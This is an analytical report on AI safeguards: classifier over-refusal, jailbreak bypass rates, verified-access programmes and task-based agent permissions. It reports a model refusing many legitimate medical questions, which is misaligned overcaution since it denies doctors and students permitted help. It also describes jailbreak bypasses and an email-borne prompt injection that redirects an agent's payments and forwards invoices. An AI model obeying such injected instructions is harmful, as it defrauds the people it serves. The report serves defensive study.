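The most detailed outside measurement is in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 6,845 questions from eight medical tests to Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

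| Type of question | Questions | Fable 5 refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rare-disease diagnosis | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| Research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exam, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exam, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| Radiology images (two tests) | 429 | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 28% of the questions overall, while the other models refused at most 0.4% on any of the written tests. On the questions it answered, Fable 5 was about as accurate as the others or better, and it got 96.6% of those from the licensing exam right.

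The refused questions weren't especially difficult. Of the 258 licensing-exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly. Most of the refusals were on basic science that every medical student has to learn, such as anatomy and pharmacology.

The rare-disease prompt described Fable 5 as assisting a specialist physician. To test whether this wording was triggering the refusals, the researchers tried a plainer prompt on the 1,115 cases it had refused, and it still refused 1,011. With the plainer prompt, it refused nearly every case from a collection of mostly severe inherited disorders in children, but only about half of those from another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these as rates for the first prompt, but they add up to the total for the second.) It was also inconsistent,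 answering two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and refusing the third.

Anthropic had said at launch that it would block most requests related to biology and chemistry, so Okonkwo and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call these refusals far outside the classifier's stated purpose. They also found it odd that none of the refused questions went to Opus 4.8, but they were using Fable 5 through their own software, where the fallback is optional. More troubling, they found the blocking so uneven that a doctor could get help with an X-ray but not with a list of a sick child's symptoms.

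The researchers asked each question only once, so some answers might change on a second attempt. They also had no access to the classifier and couldn't confirm that it caused the refusals.

### The August revision

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and generated new training examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Users should have less trouble with questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

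The 85% figure measures the change in how often the classifier fires, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no miss rate. Okonkwo and colleagues ran their tests before the revision, so repeating them would show whether the refusals of rare-disease cases have stopped.

Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger Fable 5's fallback, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic doesn't count blocking a vaccine researcher's virology question as a false positive, because the classifier is meant to block dual-use requests, but the researcher still loses a legitimate use. A classifier that follows its rules perfectly can still burden legitimate users if the rules are too broad. The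 *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, shows that Anthropic was still using extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity in September.

### Making classifiers cheaper

A classifier has to process a great deal of traffic, so it can use a lot of computing power. The 2025 version of Anthropic's system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

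One team first built a classifier that checks each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This made the system harder to bypass but increased the compute it needed by half. The team then split the work into two stages. A check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

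In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. This costs almost nothing. When the probe's score is high enough, the second classifier reads the exchange and the system combines their scores:

**Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The two make different mistakes, so together they miss fewer attacks than either does alone. The second stage also matters to scientists, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

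Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The researchers also paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
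|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious bypass of the final system in 198,000 attempts, and it took 30 hours. If attackers had succeeded at the same rate as against the previous generation, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal bypasses for the two-stage version without a probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

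Bypassing a restriction can make the model less useful to the attacker. In one test, a model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one kind of bypass and to 49% with another. The researchers warn that attackers may find bypasses that reduce accuracy less.

The 0.05% refusal rate isn't comparable with Fable 5's 5%, because it is a share of requests, whereas Anthropic counted sessions with at least one fallback. These classifiers also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's rules covered nearly all of biology. The difference suggests that much of Fable 5's over-blocking came from its broad rules rather than any inherent limit of classifiers.

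### Do stricter models discriminate better?

A model can refuse more dangerous requests just by refusing more of everything. To separate caution from discrimination, researchers give models dangerous and harmless prompts and calculate Youden's *J*:

**J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused**

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, arranged in groups of three that shared the same framing but differed in risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. A score called *J* measures how well a model separates harmful from legitimate requests, with 1 for a perfect safeguard and 0 for one that refuses at random. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *J* 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

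In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 542 prompts written by experts. They judged that models should refuse 398 of these prompts when they come from ordinary users and answer the other 144. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, which did not include Fable 5. The last column below shows *J*, calculated from their results.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | J |
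|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% | 0.81–0.84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% | 0.76–0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98–100% | 0.04–0.06 |

Grok 4.20 has a higher *J* than Sonnet 4.6, but it let through about a fifth of the dangerous prompts. *J* gives refusing harmless prompts and answering dangerous ones the same weight, which is wrong if answering one dangerous prompt could help start a pandemic. The results for Opus 4.8 are more encouraging, because it answered many more harmless prompts than Opus 4.7 and refused nearly as many dangerous ones.

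The harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. Marshall and colleagues included many such prompts on purpose, so the refusal rate for everyday biology would probably be lower.

Refusals may depend too much on wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents some routine biology tasks and others that concealed a hazard. The agents refused some routine research because it contained suspicious words, and missed hazards hidden in data such as a protein's structure. A classifier that relies on vocabulary can therefore block legitimate work and allow hazardous work in the same laboratory.

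### Adding another filter

A company that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model may want to add its own filter. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined whether this helps. The main test used 104 pairs of biology questions, each with one the model should answer and one it should refuse. The filter was meant to block no more than 20% of the harmless questions.

Claude Opus 4.5 refused 92 of the 104 dangerous questions on its own, but it also refused 31 of the harmless ones (29.8%), which exceeded the 20% target before any filter was added. A filter based on wording caught three more dangerous questions without blocking any more harmless ones. A filter that used Google's Gemini model caught no more dangerous questions and blocked 11 more harmless ones, raising the rate to 40.4%. Mahato counted malformed output against the filter, which may account for some of those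 11.

If the model refuses a share *p* of harmless questions and the filter blocks a share *d* of the rest, then:

**Harmless questions blocked = p + (1 − p) × d**

This can never be lower than *p*, so a company can't repair an over-cautious model by adding a filter to it.

The system also blocked harmless questions more often when they closely resembled dangerous ones. In an earlier test, the same model with the wording filter blocked no ordinary biology research tasks, but it blocked 21 of 47 harmless prompts that closely matched dangerous ones. Mahato cautions that no independent experts had reviewed the labels and that the filters were not production systems like Anthropic's.

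### Did safeguards stop novices?

These tests show whether a model refuses particular prompts, but a person can rephrase a question, break it into parts or try another model. Zhang and colleagues studied people with little biology experience working on difficult tasks relevant to biosecurity, sometimes for up to 13 hours. Ten participants had backgrounds outside science and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and did coding tasks, mostly one each, with or without AI.

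AI raised participants' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Among those who used it, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentage suggests. The percentage came from AI models' analysis of participants' written responses, and someone who never met a refusal would also give no sign of difficulty. Many of the tasks were biology test questions, which the safeguards may not have been designed to block. Participants also used models from mid-2025, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which had stricter protections against biological misuse. The study is good evidence that safeguards at the time left a lot of useful biology available to novices, but it can't show how well Fable 5's classifiers would stop someone making a weapon.

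Answering questions also does not prove that someone can do the laboratory work. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to mid-2025 models produced no statistically significant overall improvement in novices' performance on virology-related laboratory tasks, though those with access did somewhat better on some steps.

Anyone blocked by a strict model can also switch to a more permissive one. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 prompts that Marshall and colleagues thought models should refuse. Its answers may be less useful than a frontier model's, so Fable 5's safeguards still matter for help that weaker models can't give. But the safeguards accomplish much less when they block something an open-weight model already explains well.

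### Quick repairs and innocent users

The best argument for classifiers is that a provider can improve them quickly. Anthropic fixed the reported bypass in under three weeks and replaced the biology classifier within two months of launch. Every user of a hosted model gets the updated classifier at once. If the developer had instead filtered too much biology out of Fable 5's training data, the repair would have taken much longer and cost much more.

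Safeguards can improve or weaken quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models a few weeks after their first tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. But GPT-5.5's refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 67% to 52%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80% to 68%. A safety test run in May might therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in July.

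The main argument against classifiers is that each false positive blocks someone who did nothing wrong, and false positives can outnumber correct blocks when harmful requests are rare. Blocks may also deter legitimate users more than attackers. Someone determined to cause harm can spend 30 hours looking for a bypass, while a doctor with a patient waiting will probably give up after the second refusal. Fixing the classifier later doesn't help a doctor who needed the answer at the time.

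Falling back to a weaker model makes these errors much less harmful, except for users who need the stronger one. Opus 4.8 ranked the correct rare disease first in 27.4% of cases, about the same as GPT-5, so a doctor redirected to it would have received roughly as much help as other leading models offered.

For a model as capable as Fable 5, it seems reasonable to start with a wide safety margin and then narrow it, provided users can see when the margin affects them and have a good fallback. But better training can't remove every false positive. A vaccine developer and a weapon maker may ask the same question about growing a virus, and a classifier that sees only the question has to treat them alike. Anthropic therefore plans to give professional biologists access through programmes that check who they are.

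## Can an AI provider know who is asking, and from where?

A provider can check who its customers are if they apply in advance and have the right documents. It can't do this for everyone at short notice, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when the US government ordered it to exclude foreign nationals. Even a successful check doesn't show what a person intends to do.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could help to design a vaccine, or to design a virus that evades the immune system. Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone can invent a reason.

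### Tying answers to verified users

Wybitul proposes that providers refuse such questions by default and answer them for users who have passed a check. Experts would divide a subject into categories and choose a check for each.

| Risk | Example from pathogen biology | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Proof of identity |
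| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

As the model writes an answer, the system classifies the answer and looks up the user's credentials. It then either gives the answer or shows the user which check to complete. If the category is unclear, the system could answer but keep a more detailed log. Existing identity services would cost less than $2 per user.

A safety classifier could identify the category. Wybitul also suggests storing each sensitive subject in its own part of the model, so the system can detect when the model is using it. That was only a theory in 2025, but GRAM has since used removable modules to store subjects separately in a small model.

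The proposal assumes that experts can break dangerous knowledge into pieces that few legitimate users need. This has worked to some extent in chemistry, where the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the ingredients of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The proposal also assumes that honest users can obtain the credentials and that nearly all dangerous ones can't.

Where a provider would otherwise refuse everyone, Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement, because users gain an option and lose nothing. That is true for users, but society also has to consider who else gets in. Let *a* be the share of legitimate requests that come from people who pass the check, and *s* the share of harmful requests that do. As before, *n_L* and *n_H* are the numbers of legitimate and harmful requests, *v* is the value of answering a legitimate one, and *h* is the harm from answering a harmful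 one. Verification is then better than refusing everyone if:

**n_L·a·v > n_H·s·h + cost of verification**

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 legitimate requests and ten harmful ones in a category, and that *a* is 60% and *s* is 5%. It would answer 6,000 legitimate requests and, on average, half a harmful one. Ignoring the cost of the checks, answering is worthwhile unless a harmful answer does more than 12,000 times as much damage as a legitimate answer does good. Most hacking advice would probably pass that test, but advice on starting a pandemic might not.

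The result depends heavily on *s*, which is hard to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns that insiders can bypass verification. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Requiring a biosafety certificate therefore excludes many people who couldn't have made a weapon anyway, but not a disgruntled virologist who might be able to.

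Verification creates a different burden when it applies to questions that models currently answer for everyone. Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, not much more than the roughly 0.5% that a good classifier refuses by mistake. But the 0.85% is an average over all users, like Anthropic's 5% figure for Fable 5. A microbiologist might need to pass the check to use a model for almost any work.

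### The lookup that did not exist

Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, it later explained, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

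The rule was clear, and Anthropic could easily switch off an account, but it could not look up the context needed to tell which accounts the rule covered. Allowing access without that information would have violated the order, so the company blocked it.

Anthropic could not have built a lookup of users' nationalities in an evening from data it already had. Neither an internet address nor a payment card proves nationality. Many accounts also belong to companies, so even if Anthropic had known every account holder's nationality, it would not have known who was typing.

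This produced a huge number of false positives. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and every American among them lost access under an order that didn't apply to Americans. They could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

Access returned first for the users who were easiest to check. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Anthropic could identify from a list. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

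The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

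Nationality was also a poor proxy for danger. As written, the order let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off a British hospital's security team. The government may have been more worried about foreign spies than about criminals, but a spy could presumably recruit an American or use a US company's account.

Restricting a model to named partners is much easier to enforce, but everyone else has to wait for access. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 this way, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

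Anthropic had already updated its privacy policy in June to let it check some users' age or identity. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* described this as unlikely to bring the model back. Anthropic's list of accepted documents supports that view because it includes driving licences, which many foreign nationals hold, so a check may confirm someone's name without confirming their citizenship.

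### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

By October 2026 Anthropic was verifying members of a much smaller group, cybersecurity professionals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for approved users and leaves its other safeguards in place.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
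| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Earlier in October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. The newer targets speed up the simplest cases, but the company says high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than two weeks. A tester may therefore lose time on a job that a client has already authorised by contract, just as drone pilots with a regulator's permission still had to wait for DJI.

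Applicants verify their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can supply a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or a redacted report or contract. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

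These checks establish that an applicant does security work, which is more useful than knowing their nationality, but not that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic isn't there when it happens, so the programme also relies on monitoring. Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

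Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain off limits in every tier. Approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows, so verification reduces false positives without eliminating them.

The programme handles delay better than Anthropic could in June. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one can use the lower tier while it waits. The programme handles mistakes less well when customers connect through Anthropic's developer console. If such a customer exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. A clerical error could therefore interrupt the work of 75 testers who have done nothing wrong.

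### OpenAI's version

OpenAI took a similar approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI shifted in April from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it began a limited preview of a specialised model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

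In mid-2026 the programme had three levels. Everyone could use the standard GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, and OpenAI said this version could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. A smaller group that carried out authorised attacks could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was subject to stronger checks and account controls. Paying for a contract did not guarantee approval.

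Both companies restrict what approved customers can do for other people. OpenAI did not let approved customers resell access or build the model into products for outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval for each outside service and does not yet accept products that let outside users prompt the model themselves. These restrictions make sense because the companies have checked the security firm but not its customers.

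### Biologists have to wait longer

Verified access for biology is narrower and newer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and sends life sciences research questions to an older Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 answers them for approved professionals. Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled only the first participants at launch. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations.

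Researchers could apply for up to $50,000 in Claude credits for a project, but under this restriction those in biology and chemistry could spend them only on Opus-class models while Anthropic was setting up the programme, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Those models are still useful, but, oddly, the restriction most affects some of the work that the newest model does best. In laboratory tests, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's protein designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field.

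OpenAI also limits special biology access to institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can greatly hinder researchers doing beneficial work. The application form, *Trusted access for biology research*, covers uses such as vaccine development and supervised scientific education. In it, OpenAI asks applicants about their controls against staff misconduct, such as anonymous reporting channels and safeguards against insiders.

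Those questions address the insider problem more directly than an identity check does. The provider can't watch a virologist's laboratory, but an employer with a good reporting system may notice that something is wrong. But a scientist without an institution can't offer this protection, however trustworthy they are.

### Who is left out?

Anthropic offers Defense Access to individuals, including independent security researchers who search for software flaws for rewards and volunteers who maintain open-source software. But they need a paid plan and can't apply for Red Team Access, even if they have the same skills and certificates as someone at a testing firm. A firm that opened six months ago may also have to wait.

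Document requirements also exclude people who lack the accepted kind. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, unexpired, government-issued photo ID, and doesn't accept digital IDs, photocopies or student cards. Certificates can be even harder to obtain. Wybitul warns that some countries may not offer certificates that a provider recognises, and suggests that staff review applicants from those countries individually in the meantime.

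Providers also exclude some people on purpose. Anthropic has said it considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This caution could protect people from abusive governments, but it could also leave a legitimate security contractor that works for the police with weaker tools.

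In the formula, these exclusions all reduce *a*, the share of legitimate requests that benefit. Easier checks would raise *a*, but probably *s* too. Accepting more kinds of evidence for the same facts seems better than lowering the standard, though it takes more of the reviewers' time.

### Guessing a user's age or location

Asking for a passport may be reasonable when someone wants to write exploits, but it would be excessive for everyone who wants help with homework. A provider can instead estimate a user's age from how they use the service. OpenAI announced such a system for ChatGPT in September 2025, saying it would treat users as under 18 when in doubt and might ask for ID in some cases.

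Even fairly accurate estimates of this kind misclassify many people. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18, and misjudges 5% of each group. It would put 45,000 adults on the restricted version and 5,000 teenagers on the adult one. Treating users of uncertain age as minors puts fewer teenagers on the adult version but more adults on the restricted one.

An adult mistaken for a teenager can appeal by showing ID, but a teenager who gets the adult version has little reason to complain. Appeals therefore correct false positives much better than false negatives. They also mean that misjudged adults have to give up the most privacy.

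Location is easier to estimate than age because a provider can usually infer a user's country from their internet connection, though the result may be wrong. Blocking a feature by region lets a company follow different national laws without applying the strictest one everywhere. In January 2026, for example, xAI said it was blocking its Grok chatbot from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in places where doing so is illegal.

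Even a regional block that works perfectly can fail to protect victims, because an image made in a country that allows it can be posted online and seen by the victim's neighbours, wherever they live. For this kind of harm, where the user makes the image matters much less than whether the person in it has consented. A single worldwide rule would protect victims better, but it would also block some images that are legal and that the subject wanted.

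Restricting access by organisation is more reliable than guessing a user's identity or location from their internet connection. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations, it could check their names and addresses against public registers. But an organisation's address doesn't show where each employee works.

### What users have to give up

An identity check creates sensitive data that someone then has to protect. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect photos of identity documents and, in some cases, a live selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns the selfie into a template of the user's face and compares it with the document. If this data leaks, users can't change their faces the way they could change a password.

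Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. It also says it does not train models on them. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* found no specific retention period in Anthropic's guidance, only a statement that Persona deletes data in line with the law. A fixed deletion deadline would be easier for users to evaluate.

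Using one specialist may be safer than having every AI company store passports itself, but it makes the specialist a more attractive target. ID Tech notes that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about vendors accumulating large amounts of identity data. Users may also distrust the vendor for other reasons. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026, then dropped it after users objected, partly because of Persona's investors.

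The other privacy problem is the link between a person's name and their questions. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and those details would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should help some large customers by keeping this data in cloud storage that the customers control. Individuals with Defense Access don't have that option, so they have to trust Anthropic with their data.

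People can avoid these drawbacks of verified-access programmes by staying with the ordinary models, which makes the checks much easier to justify than requiring everyone to show ID to use AI at all. However, Anthropic sometimes asks other users for ID as part of routine checks, and those users may have less choice.

### Borrowed and stolen accounts

A provider verifies a person once, but the account may send requests for months afterward. Other context-dependent restrictions have the same gap between check and use. If someone steals a verified tester's login, the provider's records will still show a trusted professional.

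Better account security narrows the gap. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Members who don't comply return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT, which is a mild way of failing closed. In October, Anthropic still allowed Defense Access customers to connect their software with digital keys, but only if the keys expired within seven days. It plans to stop accepting these keys on 15 December.

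These measures make theft harder but don't stop an approved user from passing answers to a friend. Monitoring might reveal this if the requests no longer fit the work the user described, though a few copied answers would be easy to miss.

Checks also make it much harder to create accounts in bulk, because each account needs a convincing passport and selfie. Anthropic says that people who try to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. However, it doesn't normally require these checks for the ordinary models they copy.

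### Who decides whom to trust?

Verified access gives providers a lot of power over other people's work. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the same company reviews the new application. OpenAI considers how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which may favour a large firm over an unknown researcher with a good idea.

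Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. Government involvement is sensible for tests of American power grids, and officials may know about threats that a company doesn't. But it could disadvantage a foreign bank or a critic of the government.

Some of the caution may come from fear of liability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give defenders better AI than attackers, recommends blocking tasks such as writing exploits for most users but allowing them for authorised researchers, including academics. It adds that developers may hesitate to grant this access widely without explicit approval from policymakers. Clear legal standards for what counts as a reasonable check on users could make companies more willing to accept small firms and independent researchers.

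Despite these problems, verified access seems better than refusing everyone for most cybersecurity work, because defenders need the same skills as attackers and many defenders can prove what they do. The case for verified access is weaker for the most dangerous biology, where one insider could cause enormous harm. In both fields, providers should give rejected applicants a specific reason and let them appeal to someone outside the company.

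## Should an AI agent's permissions be fixed or depend on its task?

It depends mainly on how varied the agent's work is. A fixed list of permissions suits an agent that does one job, while a general assistant needs permissions that change with the task. In tests, task-based permissions have blocked most attempts to hijack agents without making the agents much less useful. But some limits should apply to every task, especially those that stop an agent from weakening its own safeguards.

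An agent's tools may let it search a mailbox, edit a file, make a payment or open a web page. A model that only answers questions can give bad financial advice, but an agent with access to a bank account can lose the money directly. The agent's permissions determine which tools it may use and how, including which accounts it may pay. A developer can set these permissions in advance for every task, or have the system derive them from each request and check every action against them.

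### An invoice with instructions in it

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay an invoice from a printing firm. The email with the invoice also contains a notice that the printing firm has changed its bank account and an instruction to forward the company's other invoices to an outside address, both written by an attacker. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads while it works. It can succeed because a language model receives both the user's request and the email as text, and may follow instructions in either.

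A fixed list that allows email and payments would permit everything the attacker wants. A list that forbids payments would prevent the theft but make the agent useless for this job. A more careful list might allow payments only to accounts already in the company's records, which would keep the money from the attacker but also block a genuine change of bank details. The agent could still forward the invoices, because the list has to allow email for other tasks.

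A task-based policy can block the forwarding too, because paying an invoice doesn't require sending email. If the company next asks the agent to send the same invoices to its accountant, the policy for that task can allow it. This applies the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the permissions the work requires.

### Writing a policy for each request

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) introduced in *Contextual Agent Security*, uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model reads the request, the instructions for the available tools, and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as users' email addresses and file names. It then lists the allowed actions, with conditions and a plain-language reason for each. For example, when a user named Alice asked for replies to urgent work emails, the policy let the agent send email from her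 to work addresses if the subject line contained "urgent", and forbade it to delete anything.

A program that doesn't use a language model then checks each action the agent proposes against the policy. If the program rejects an action, it returns the reason so the agent can try something else. The model that writes the policy never sees the text of incoming emails, so an attacker can't use an email to change the policy.

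Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the permissive fixed policy and was much safer. Some tasks failed because Conseca's policies denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, and the simple agent couldn't find another way to finish. But the comparison overstates Conseca's advantage, because the two fixed policies are extremes and a sensible administrator would write one in between.

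The security test was also small. The researchers planted an email telling the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. The user had let whoever wrote those emails decide what the agent should do, and Conseca had to write its policy without reading them. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that this is a basic limitation. In the invoice example, Conseca could restrict payment to the printer's usual account only if the developer had included the company's supplier records in the trusted information.

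*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections. Conseca assumes that the model writing the policies is safe, and an agent under an attacker's control could plan its actions to get around the policy.

### Permissions that can shrink but not grow

The Progent system (Shi, He et al., 2025) can change an agent's permission policy as the agent learns more. Each rule in the policy names a tool and sets conditions on its use, such as allowing a payment only to a particular account. Progent blocks any action that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it.

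For the invoice, Progent might first let the agent search only for emails from the printer. After the agent found the invoice, a language model would propose also letting it look up suppliers and make a payment. Once the agent had looked up the printer's account in the company's records, the model would restrict the payment to that account.

The attacker's email might persuade the model to add permission to forward the invoices as well. To prevent this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a program that can check logical conditions for every possible action. If *A(P)* is the set of actions that the current policy allows and *A(P′)* is the set that the new one would allow, then:

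**Apply the new policy automatically only if A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

The new policy can't allow anything that the old one didn't unless a person approves the change or a setting that the user chose in advance permits it. Adding the payment permission would loosen the policy, so the user would have to approve that step too, even though it is legitimate.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads.

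| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written at the start and never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every loosening approved | 1.0% |
| Policy updated, with every loosening refused | slightly under 1.0% |
| Policy updated, with a person reviewing the first policy and every loosening | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first policy, before any updates, so a policy that depends on the task but stays fixed until the task ends gives most of the protection. Approving every update made the agent slightly safer still and helped it complete more tasks.

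Restrictions work much better when they account for details of how a tool is used, such as the recipient. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that removes whole tools the task doesn't seem to need. With this defence, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded, because the defence could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Three classifiers meant to detect planted instructions also did badly, with many false positives and false negatives.

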